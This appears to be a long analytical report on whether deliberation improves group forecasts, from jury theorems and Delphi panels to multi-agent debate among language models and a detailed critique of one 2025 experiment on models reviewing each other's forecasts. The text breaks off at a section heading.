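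*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) develops a general theory in which each person starts with some of the available evidence, may share it, and may absorb what others share. A vote can go wrong in three ways: it can overcount widespread evidence, give poorly informed people as much weight as well-informed ones, or miss conclusions that require combining several people's evidence. Deliberation reliably reduces the last two problems, but it can either reduce or increase overcounting.

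They prove two jury theorems, which are results about how often a majority vote is right as a group grows. Both set a limit that no group can exceed, because even all the evidence together may point the wrong way. With *S* independent pieces of evidence, each with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the truth and a standard deviation of *σ*, someone who knew everything would be right with a probability of

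$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If *σ* is 2, a single piece of evidence gives the right answer 69 percent of the time and five pieces together give it 87 percent of the time.

With five pieces of evidence and no deliberation, the theorem guarantees that a large group will approach this limit only if each person has a better than 87 percent chance of knowing each piece, which makes them more likely than not to know all five. With deliberation, people can also learn evidence that others share. Suppose each person starts with a 20 percent chance of knowing each piece and an 85 percent chance of absorbing it if someone shares it. Once a piece is shared, each person knows it with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.15, or 88 percent, which is just enough. The group must also be large, and new members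 must keep contributing evidence.

Dietrich and Spiekermann then simulated groups of nine and found four situations in which deliberation could make the vote less accurate. In the first, each person starts with evidence that nobody else has, as classic jury theorems assume. In the second, people rarely share evidence but absorb nearly everything they hear. In the third, some evidence is much easier to share than the rest, and in the fourth, some is much easier to absorb. In all four, the harm came from overcounting some of the evidence. They recommend that everyone contribute substantially and that no type of evidence have an advantage, though their claim that this generally helps is a conjecture supported by simulations.

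These results concern majority votes, but averages of probabilities have a similar weakness. If three of five forecasters rely on the same article, a simple average counts it three times. A vivid news story that one member posts and everyone reads could also be counted repeatedly, especially if members find their more technical evidence harder to explain.

Pivato and Ding (2019), in *Deliberation and Epistemic Democracy*, model people who disclose private information to persuade others. They find that whether deliberation helps depends on factors including the group's size, its voting rule and whether it has neutral members for the others to persuade.

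### Withholding a colleague's forecast

People may also ignore good evidence because changing their minds would make them look bad. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. Two experts each make a forecast from a piece of private evidence, then receive more evidence and make a second forecast. Before the second forecast, a platform may show one expert the other's first forecast. A decision-maker eventually sees all the forecasts, so the platform controls only what the expert knows while revising.

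The crucial assumption is that the experts have career concerns, meaning that their pay depends on how able they appear once the outcome is known. In the basic model, they earn nothing directly for accuracy. An expert who receives evidence against their first forecast may stand by it in the hope that it was right, and learning that a colleague agreed with it makes this more tempting.

Lukyanov finds conditions under which a platform's best policy is to reveal some agreements and no disagreements. This works because silence then becomes evidence of disagreement. Suppose a colleague agrees in 60 of 100 cases, and the platform reveals half of those agreements. It stays silent in the other 70 cases, and the colleague disagreed in 40 of them. An expert who hears nothing should raise the probability of disagreement from 40 to 57 percent, which may be enough to make them follow the new evidence.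 Revealing more agreements than necessary would only encourage more people to stick to their first forecast.

With two colleagues, the platform can avoid random disclosure by sending a confirmation only when both agree with the expert. This rule and random disclosure can each still improve decisions when accurate final forecasts earn a small reward.

The best policy gains little over showing every forecast, about three more correct decisions per thousand in one illustrative case. It can also be the wrong choice when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing an event is nine times as bad as a false alarm, withholding all feedback can be better than revealing some agreements. The results also depend on the assumption that the experts' first forecasts are informative, although the basic model has another equilibrium in which both experts ignore their evidence.

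This argument is theoretical, and it fits some forecasters better than others. Analysts whose superiors can see every change of mind may well have such career concerns. Those concerns should matter less to anonymous Delphi panellists, or to tournament forecasters who compete on accuracy. There can be other reasons to hide numbers, and researchers have also tried withholding them from groups of language models.

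### When exchange should help

Exchanging numbers should improve a group's average if the people who know least are the most willing to revise their estimates. But people don't know who is most accurate, so they have to rely on confidence, their own and other people's, and a group tends to follow its most confident members. In *Wise teamwork* (2021), Silver, Mellers and Tetlock studied face-to-face discussions of numerical questions about subjects such as distances, historical dates and stock prices. Participants nearly always expected discussion to help, but its effects were mixed. Groups were more likely to improve on the average of their first answers when their more accurate members had also been more confident before the discussion.

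This condition is easier to meet on some questions than on others. *Tricky* questions are those people tend to answer confidently but wrongly, such as whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a Delphi-like experiment in which a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was. Most of the learning came from people who had said they were undecided, and those who were confidently wrong had less reason to listen to others.

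Exchanging answers may be particularly risky on yes-or-no questions. Becker cites evidence that confident people tend to be more accurate on such questions only when the majority is already right. When the majority is wrong, they tend to be less accurate, so exchanging answers could make the error worse. Becker found no experiments that had tested this in groups that only exchanged and revised their answers. This gap matters for forecasting because most tournament questions are yes-or-no, although forecasters can use a probability such as 0.6 to express doubt that a plain "yes" would hide.

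Exchanging reasons should help most when members hold different evidence, share most of it, and judge it on its merits. It helps little if everyone has read the same documents, and it may reduce accuracy if only one striking fact gets shared. An organiser can make a gain more likely by having people research a question separately and collecting everyone's written reasons before they see each other's forecasts. The organiser can also ask for confidence ratings and check, on questions that have already resolved, whether the more confident members were usually more accurate.

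## Why deliberation was expected to help language models, and why it might not

An organiser can give a Delphi questionnaire to a dozen language models in a few minutes. The models won't drop out between rounds, and they have no career reason to stick to their first answers. But models trained on much the same text may have little new information to exchange. The room for improvement also depends on how accurate they are without deliberation.

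### How well models forecast in late 2026

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its market questions come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, while a program generates its dataset questions from sources such as Yahoo! Finance. Epoch AI points out that nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer, so they can't be in the models' training data.

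In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026, and they seem to have done so slightly early. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

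A high *p*-value means that the data don't show a clear difference between two forecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equally good. The comparison also relies on superforecasters' predictions that the institute last collected in July 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

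Dominus (2026) raises a different objection in *The Copier Line*, which is that entrants answering ForecastBench's market questions see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50 percent scores 50. On 11 August 2026, Cassi's system stood at 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters at 75.6. Dominus calculates that an entrant who copied the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

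The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill on these questions came from the market. The superforecasters saw prices too, so this doesn't make the comparison with them unfair. But a model given a market price starts from a crowd's estimate, so its forecast is closer to a second-round estimate than to an independent first one.

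Metaculus runs a better-controlled contest, in which bots and professional human forecasters answer the same questions and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The score compares the combined forecast of the ten best bots with that of ten professionals, and zero means a tie. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, they scored −1.25 on 99 questions (95 percent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, again too close to zero to show which group was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer.

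Many of the leading systems already combine several models. Cassi's system generates sub-questions, searches for news and has several models forecast. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast. This process includes some elements of structured deliberation, but the leaderboard scores whole systems, so it can't show how much any one step contributes.

### Reasons for optimism

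Early models were poor forecasters on their own. In a 2023 tournament, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than guessing 50 percent every time. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) tested whether a group of models would do better. They used 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, and twelve models ranging from GPT-4 to the much smaller Mistral 7B. Each model answered every question three times, within about two days of the question opening.

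The models' median forecast was more accurate than forecasting 50 percent on every question, and its accuracy was not statistically different from that of the human crowd, to which 925 people contributed. This result was promising, but it didn't establish that the two were equally accurate, because thirty-one questions are too few to detect a moderate difference. The models' average forecast was also significantly above 50 percent, although the outcomes were almost evenly split between "yes" and "no", and averaging can't remove a bias towards "yes" that the models share.

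In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median and let them revise their forecasts. The models' accuracy improved by 17 to 28 percent. So the models could make some use of another forecaster's estimate, which any kind of deliberation requires. But averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than letting the models revise.

A model can improve its forecast after seeing the human median and still be less accurate than a simple average of the two. Suppose a model forecasts a probability of 0.4, the human median is 0.8, and the event happens. If the model moves to 0.5, its squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.25, an improvement of 31 percent. The average of the two original forecasts is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16, so the model moved in the right direction but not far enough to match it.

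Multi-agent debate seemed to offer more, because models could also exchange arguments. In the usual version, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, and then a majority vote decides the group's answer. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, credit Du and colleagues with early gains in mathematical and strategic reasoning from this kind of debate. Liang and colleagues instead had models argue against each other with a judge, to stop them getting stuck in one line of thought.

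Deliberation suits mathematics well because a model can check a line of its calculation once another model points out a mistake there. A forecaster who reads that a government will probably fall by June cannot check that prediction in the same way. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, makes a similar distinction and adds that even on checkable questions, a discussion may converge on the answer of whichever member sounds most confident.

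### Voting without debate

Most early claims for debate were based on comparisons between a group and a single model, but a group can beat a single model just by voting. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debate from that of voting on seven benchmarks of arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and preference labelling. They had five copies of a model answer, and scored the majority vote before and after debate. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the setup in which every model saw every other model's answer during debate.

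| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote with no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Voting without debate did best with both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and two-round debate comes from one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the five copies were right 99 percent of the time when they voted straight away and 76 percent after two rounds of debate. Across the other six benchmarks, the two methods tied at about 73 percent. The results therefore give little reason to spend extra compute on debate, though they don't show that it is usually harmful.

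These are small models from 2024. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, gave similar results on school mathematics, where voting scored 94.3 percent and the best debate scored 94.0. Debate looked slightly better when Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On medical questions, those groups scored 84.2 percent after two rounds of debate and 82.4 percent with a plain vote.

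### How shared errors limit averaging

If voting or averaging does most of the work, its limits matter. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but two models that learned from the same websites may miss in the same direction. Suppose *n* forecasts have errors with the same variance *σ*², and every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*. The variance of the mean's error adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, and divides the total by *n*²:

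$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

When the errors of three forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the mean's error is 2.2/3, or 73 percent, of a single forecast's. If the errors were uncorrelated, it would be 33 percent. With a correlation of 0.6, adding more forecasts reduces the variance only a little further, as the table shows.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasts | 12 forecasts | 100 forecasts |
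|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 27% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.77 | 85% | 79% | 77% |

Adding more forecasts cannot reduce the variance below *r* times that of one forecast. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the forecasters share, such as a lean towards "yes". Adding forecasters does not reduce this bias.

Copies of one model are an extreme case of correlated errors. Averaging ten runs of Alur and colleagues' system lowered its Brier score by only about 4 percent. If bias is small, the formula implies a correlation of about 0.96 between the runs' errors, which leaves almost no independent error for averaging to remove.

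Different models may also make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, they did so 60 percent of the time. Two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time on a question with four options. This suggests that models share misconceptions, but the 60 percent is a rate of agreement on multiple-choice questions, so it can't be used in the formula as a correlation of 0.6.

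*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) directly measured the correlation between language models' forecast errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The pairwise correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise, and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research.

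That description goes too far, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of questions, half of which resolve "yes". Each forecasts 0.5 plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are usually too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show by itself that the models share mistakes. It is also comparable with the human figures only if those researchers calculated theirs in the same way on similar questions.

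The figure does correctly show how little averaging these three models would gain, about 15 percent, because the Brier score measures the same distance from the outcome. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Schoenegger and colleagues found the same tendency in an earlier generation of models. Newer systems that search for news may show it less.

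In Metaculus's bot tournaments, too, averaging more bots' forecasts soon stopped helping. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores then got worse as Metaculus added weaker bots. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

Weighting models' forecasts can beat a simple average without any deliberation. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models and used 160 older questions to learn how much weight each model should get. On 94 newer questions, whose outcomes no model could have seen in training, the weighted forecast had a lower Brier score than every individual model and every standard average. A plain logistic regression did about as well as a neural network, so the gain from weighting didn't depend on a complicated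 rule.

Douven's results also show why researchers should be careful with older questions. The large commercial models appeared 35.8 percent better than small local ones on the full set, but only 8.9 percent better on questions that resolved after all the models' training ended, so some of their apparent forecasting skill probably came from remembering outcomes in their training data.

When the models' errors are highly correlated, averaging their forecasts cancels less of the error, which leaves deliberation more room to improve on the average. But if the errors come from the same gaps in the models' knowledge, no member of the group has the missing fact, and discussion can't supply it.

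### Debate as an urn

Choi and colleagues also have a mathematical argument for why debate adds so little. It resembles a classic puzzle about an urn with 3 red balls and 2 blue ones. Draw a ball at random, then put it back with another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls starts at 0.6. There is a 60 percent chance of drawing red, which raises the share to 4/6, and a 40 percent chance of drawing blue, which lowers it to 3/6. The expected share afterwards is

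$$0.6 \times \frac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \frac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

The same holds for every later draw. Individual urns may drift until they are nearly all red or nearly all blue, but the average over many urns stays at 0.6. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale.

In the theory, each model has such an urn. The red balls represent the weight it gives to the correct answer, and the other colours represent wrong answers. The model answers by drawing a ball, and when it reads another model's answer it adds a ball of that colour. Suppose all the models start with the same urn of *T* balls, a share *p* of which are red, and each reads *n* answers, including its own. On average *np* of those answers are correct, so the expected new share is

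$$\frac{Tp + np}{T + n} = p$$

Debate persuades some models to adopt correct answers and others to adopt wrong ones. The two effects balance, so on average each model is no more likely to be right after debate than before it.

Voting, by contrast, turns a small advantage into a larger one. If five models each start with the urn above and answer independently, each is right 60 percent of the time and the majority is right 68 percent. If all five then read all five answers and answer again, each is still right 60 percent of the time on average, but the majority is right only 67 percent. The models have added the same balls to their urns, so they are now more likely to be right or wrong together.

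Something similar would happen to the mean of a set of probabilities. Suppose the mean is 0.6 and a discussion is equally likely to move it to 0.5 or 0.7. If the event happens, the squared error is 0.16 before the discussion and averages 0.17 after it. Random movement makes the expected Brier score worse, so a discussion has to move the mean towards the truth more than away from it just to keep the expected score the same.

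Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the five models' average accuracy from round to round, and found that it stayed roughly the same. This supports the theory, though accuracy could also stay the same for other reasons, such as the models' answers having no effect on one another.

### Where forecasting may not fit the urn

The proof assumes that all members of a group start with identical beliefs and see each other's answers. This describes copies of one model reading the same documents quite well, but it fits a mixed group less well because different models start from different beliefs. Mixing models still doesn't guarantee a gain, because Choi and colleagues show that a mixed group's pooled belief may also be a martingale, meaning that deliberation doesn't change it on average. Schneider and Schramm's experiment tested both kinds of group on real forecasts.

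A more important assumption is that every answer adds one ball, whatever reasons come with it. Forecasters who agree on 0.4 for different reasons may all move well below it once they share those reasons, but the urn model treats their agreement only as several votes for 0.4. Forecasting questions often depend on scattered news, so models that search separately may well find different evidence. The InfoDelphi procedure deliberately gives models different documents.

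The theory also gives right and wrong answers equal influence. The human networks that Becker and colleagues studied improved because people with larger errors revised more, and models might gain in the same way if the accurate ones revised less. Choi and colleagues tested this idea by preventing any model from changing an answer once it was correct. After five rounds, average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.9 percent. Forecasters cannot do this, because it requires knowing the outcome. A realistic substitute, in which models kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, reached 75.2 percent, which was better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9 percent for a vote on the models' initial answers.

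Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried two other ways to make debate favor correct answers. They generated a larger pool of answers and started the debate from a varied selection, so that the correct answer was more likely to be among them. They also trained models to state their confidence from 0 to 10, rewarding them when it matched their accuracy, and to take other models' confidence into account. The methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six question-answering benchmarks.

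This is the best evidence here that debate among copies of one model can improve on a vote. The part about confidence should carry over to forecasting, where developers could train models on resolved questions. Choosing starting answers for variety is riskier. An unusual answer to a multiple-choice question may be the right one, but among ten forecasts clustered around 0.2, a stray 0.9 is more likely to be a mistake. The proof that variety helps also assumes that debate is no less likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers, which may not hold for probabilities.

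Pokharel and Dantu found direct evidence that some models do more than average each other's answers. They gave groups of three copies of a model a list of symptoms and had them rank possible diseases, with probabilities, over five rounds. Each copy saw its own last answer and one neighbour's. If the copies had only moved towards each other, the probability of a disease could not have risen above the highest value any copy gave it at the start. But with Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct disease often did.

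The study's explanation is that each copy has a hidden "anchor", an internal belief that keeps pulling on its answer regardless of its neighbours' responses. The estimated anchors helped to predict new runs for Llama, barely helped for Qwen3 32B, and made predictions worse for gpt-oss-20b. The study had only ten medical cases, so these differences between model families are uncertain. If the explanation is right, the rise is also weaker evidence for deliberation, because a copy that moves towards its own anchor might get there by reconsidering the question on its own.

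### Conformity, stubbornness and lost facts

People herd partly because they fear standing out. Models have no obvious reason to herd, but Qian cites several studies in which models abandoned correct answers in response to invalid arguments, or in which weaker models deferred to more assertive ones. Training that rewards models for being agreeable to users may also make them agreeable to each other.

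Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked what happened to the evidence as models converged. They split the background information for 710 ethical dilemmas and 1,044 news issues into short factual statements and marked the ones that could change someone's judgement. They gave each model in a group some of the facts and a position, "yes" or "no". The models then discussed the issue for three rounds, and the researchers checked which facts still appeared in their messages.

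The models' positions became more alike while their discussions lost important facts. In the worst case, groups of GPT-4.1 discussing news lost about 72 percent of the important facts by the third round. When every model could read every other model's messages, the loss on news was 68 percent for GPT-4.1, 35 percent for Gemini 3 and 28 percent for Qwen 3.5. The newer models kept far more but still lost at least a fifth of the important facts on both kinds of issue.

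A fact missing from a third-round message may already have influenced the models that read it in the first round, so these figures overstate how much information the group failed to use. The loss matters more when each round builds only on the previous round's messages, because a fact that drops out can't easily return. Organisers of a forecasting panel can avoid this by keeping the first-round rationales visible until the final estimates. Running only a few rounds, as Delphi and IDEA panels do, also limits the loss.

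In Qian's own experiment, models changed their answers much less. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions about politics and society, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies under friendly instructions, compared with 10 to 19 percent under hostile ones. Even so, 92 to 97 percent of final choices matched the initial ones, both in same-model groups and in groups that mixed models from different companies.

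In both experiments, the models ended near their own prior view, as the anchor explanation would predict. The results seem to contradict each other because the experiments started the models in different places. Wan and colleagues assigned positions that a model might not otherwise have taken, and they report that the final positions were still close to what the underlying model favoured. Qian let the models choose their own positions, and the models kept them. If forecasting models behave the same way, a lean that they all share would survive even a lively discussion.

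Neither experiment measured accuracy, and opinion questions have no right answer. Qian's measure is also coarse, because it counts a model as unchanged if it becomes less sure of its choice but keeps it. After a challenge, one of the models, Qwen3.8 27B, often went from completely agreeing to mostly agreeing with its earlier position. A forecaster could express the same shift by lowering a probability from 0.9 to 0.8, which would reduce the squared error from 0.81 to 0.64 if the event didn't happen.

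## A direct test: language models reviewing each other's forecasts

In December 2025, Schneider and Schramm published an experiment that measured forecast accuracy. Groups of three language models forecast real events, read each other's reasoning and forecast again. Groups of different models became slightly more accurate after this exchange, but groups of the same model did not. The small gains may mean that models with different training can correct each other's mistakes, but other explanations also fit.

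### How the experiment worked

The 202 yes-or-no questions came from a tournament for forecasting bots that Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025, and all had resolved by the time of the experiment. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To give them background, Schneider and Schramm collected comments about each question from Metaculus and had Gemini condense them into three short, non-overlapping texts.

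A mixed group had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and a same-model group had three copies of one of them. In the *shared* information condition, every member read all three texts, and in the *distributed* condition, each member read a different one. Mixed groups answered every question in both conditions. Same-model groups were assigned questions in rotation, with GPT-5's copies answering the first, Claude's the second, Gemini's the third, and so on.

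The first prompt came from the template that Metaculus uses for its own bots. It casts the model as a "professional forecaster interviewing for a job", asks how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve each way, and reminds it that the world usually changes slowly. Schneider and Schramm also asked the model to summarise the important information, explain why its forecast was not higher or lower, and describe what would change it. The answers gave the other models specific points to agree or disagree with.

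In the second round, each model read the rationales and probabilities of "Forecaster 2" and "Forecaster 3". The prompt asked which of their arguments it had not considered, whether it found them convincing, and how far, if at all, it should change its forecast. The models then gave their final forecasts without replying to each other. The procedure resembles a two-round Delphi panel in which panelists see each other's full reasons. The group forecast was the median of the three models' forecasts, and the main measure was log loss.

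One question was whether Americans would file more than 220,000 initial claims for unemployment benefits in the week ending 21 June 2025. The first text reported 247,000 claims in the week ending 31 May, the most in eight months. The second reported that employers had announced 93,816 job cuts in May, 47 percent more than a year earlier, and that private employers had added only 37,000 jobs. The third listed the states where claims had risen or fallen most and named some large companies that had announced layoffs.

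When information was shared, all three models had the latest count, which was 27,000 above the threshold, but when it was distributed, only one did. The model with the list of states would have evidence that claims had risen, but not how high they were. If it started at 0.6 and then read a rationale that mentioned the 247,000 claims, it would have a good reason to raise its forecast. Schneider and Schramm therefore expected deliberation to help most when the information was distributed.

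### Small gains for mixed groups

The table shows the average scores of the group medians before and after deliberation. Negative changes are improvements.

| Group and information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | *p* | Brier score before | Brier score after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Mixed, distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 | 0.153 | 0.145 | 0.26 |
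| Same-model, distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.90 |
| Same-model, shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.12 |

Both kinds of mixed group improved by about 4 percent in log loss, but only the result with shared information was statistically significant. That gain corresponds to a rise from 60.6 to 61.8 percent in the typical probability (the geometric mean) that these groups gave to what actually happened.

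In the mixed groups, taking the median of the first-round forecasts improved accuracy more than the deliberation that followed. Other figures in the paper imply that a single first-round forecast in the mixed groups with shared information had an average log loss of 0.529. The median reduced this to 0.501, and deliberation reduced it further to 0.481. With distributed information, the median reduced the loss from 0.542 to 0.475, and deliberation reduced it to 0.453. In the same-model groups with shared information, the median reduced the loss from 0.540 to 0.525, but deliberation raised it to 0.545, slightly worse than a single forecast.

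Schneider and Schramm also plotted how often events happened at each level of forecast probability and saw no consistent change in calibration after deliberation. The largest departure was at forecasts of around 0.8 in the same-model groups with shared information. Few questions can have had forecasts that high, so one or two unexpected outcomes could have caused it.

### How strong the evidence is

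The study made four main comparisons and did not correct for multiple testing. If the comparisons were independent and deliberation had no effect in any of them, there would still be about a 19 percent chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05. The strict Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125. The result for mixed groups with shared information does not meet this threshold, with a *p*-value of 0.017 for log loss and 0.014 for the Brier score.

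The observed improvement of 0.020 is also smaller than 0.023, the true improvement that Schneider and Schramm calculate they had an 80 percent chance of detecting in this condition. If 0.020 is the true effect, a repeat of the study with 202 new questions would reach significance only about two-thirds of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.036, so the real gain could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

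Results in the distributed condition were much noisier, and only improvements of at least 0.047 were reliably detectable, more than twice the improvement in the mixed groups. An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.022 in the distributed condition would require roughly 900 questions. The two mixed conditions gave almost the same estimate, which is mildly reassuring, but they are not independent confirmations because they used the same models on the same questions.

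### Comparing mixed and same-model groups

The paper's main conclusion is that deliberation helps mixed groups but not same-model groups. However, the paper tests each kind of group separately and never tests the difference between them. One result can easily be significant and another not, even when the true effects are the same. The two mixed conditions, for example, had similar estimated effects, but −0.020 was significant and −0.022 was not.

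The paper does not test the difference between mixed and same-model groups directly, but its standard deviations allow a rough test. With shared information, the mixed groups' change was better by 0.040, with a standard error of about 0.016. That gap of about 2.5 standard errors is fairly strong evidence of a difference. With distributed information, the evidence is weak: the gap is 0.030 and the standard error about 0.027, or 1.1 standard errors. This calculation treats the two kinds of group as independent, although they answered the same questions. Schneider and Schramm have released their data, so a question-by-question comparison could give a better test.

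The paper gives two sample sizes for the same-model groups. In one place it describes 606 groups in each information condition, with copies of every model answering every question. Elsewhere it describes the models taking turns, which produces only 202. The reported statistics fit 202. With shared information, the change of 0.020 and its standard deviation of 0.194 give a *t*-value of 1.47 for 202 groups, as the paper reports. For 606 groups, the *t*-value would be 2.54, which would have made the decline significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.01.

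The decline came almost entirely from Gemini:

| Copies of | Shared: before | Shared: change | Distributed: before | Distributed: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.485 | +0.009 | 0.483 | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.437 | −0.002 | 0.440 | −0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.651 | +0.052 | 0.627 | +0.047 |

None of these six changes was significant, and each rests on only 67 or 68 questions. Still, Claude's copies with distributed information improved nearly as much as the mixed groups did. Without the Gemini groups, same-model deliberation made almost no difference with shared information and helped slightly with distributed information. The data therefore fit a narrower conclusion, that deliberation hurt Gemini's copies and did little for the others. Because the models took turns, Gemini may also have been given harder questions, so its high log loss doesn't prove that it was the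 worst forecaster.

### Most questions resolved "no"

According to Metaculus, 80 percent of the tournament's yes-or-no questions resolved "no". A constant forecast of 20 percent on every question would have had a log loss of 0.500 and a Brier score of 0.160. Before deliberation, the mixed groups with shared information scored 0.501 and 0.162, no better than the constant forecast. The same-model groups did worse than the constant forecast both before and after deliberation.

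The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew in advance that the figure would be 80 percent. But Metaculus notes that about 70 percent of the questions on its main site resolve "no", and a constant forecast of 30 percent would have had a log loss of 0.526, about the same as that of the same-model groups. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing forecasting methods on two other sets of questions, and none beat a constant forecast equal to the rate of "yes" outcomes either.

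Deliberation improved the score of the mixed groups with shared information to 0.481, which beat the constant forecast. But when a forecaster starts this close to the base rate, simpler corrections may work as well. An organiser could pull every first-round median towards 20 or 30 percent and see whether that improves the score by 0.020 without any deliberation. The paper has no such comparison.

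Some of the gain may also come from using the median, which can shift even when exchanging numbers leaves the mean unchanged. Suppose three models forecast 0.05, 0.10 and 0.45. Their mean is 0.20 and their median is 0.10. If each moves halfway to the mean, the mean is still 0.20 but the median rises to 0.15. On a question that resolves "yes", log loss falls from 2.30 to 1.90, although the models exchanged only their forecasts. Averaging the first forecasts instead of taking their median might therefore have produced some of the same improvement. Comparing the second-round median with the first-round mean would test this.

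### Why the experiment could not test pooling

The mixed groups gained about as much with shared information as with distributed information. Schneider and Schramm point out that the facts may not have been worth combining, so this result isn't good evidence that models don't benefit from combining different facts.

Models made their first-round forecasts after reading none of the texts, one of them, or all three. In the mixed groups, the average log loss was 0.567 with no text, 0.542 with one and 0.529 with three. In the same-model groups, it barely changed. None of the differences was significant. If a fact doesn't improve the forecast of the model that has it, passing the fact to another model shouldn't help either.

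This result surprised the researchers because, when the models had more to read, their rationales looked better and often cited facts that seemed relevant. The researchers suggest that condensing the comments may have removed important detail, or that the extra information may have made the models overconfident.

The comparison doesn't show that the texts were useless, though. Reading all three had an estimated benefit of 0.038, nearly twice that of deliberation, but the standard error is 0.039, so the data are consistent with both a useful effect and no effect.

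In either case, the experiment had little chance of detecting pooling. Going from one text to three improved a mixed group's individual forecasts by only 0.013. Even if deliberation had passed on every fact, the gain would have been about that size, far below the 0.047 that could be reliably detected in the distributed condition. A better test needs more questions, and evidence that clearly improves a model's forecast when the model reads it.

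Distributing information may also help in another way. The first-round medians of mixed groups whose members had each read only one text scored 0.475, better than the 0.501 of mixed groups whose members had all read everything. This could be chance, but members who read different texts may also make less similar errors, so more of those errors cancel out in the median. Li and colleagues built their system around this idea.

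### No models revised alone

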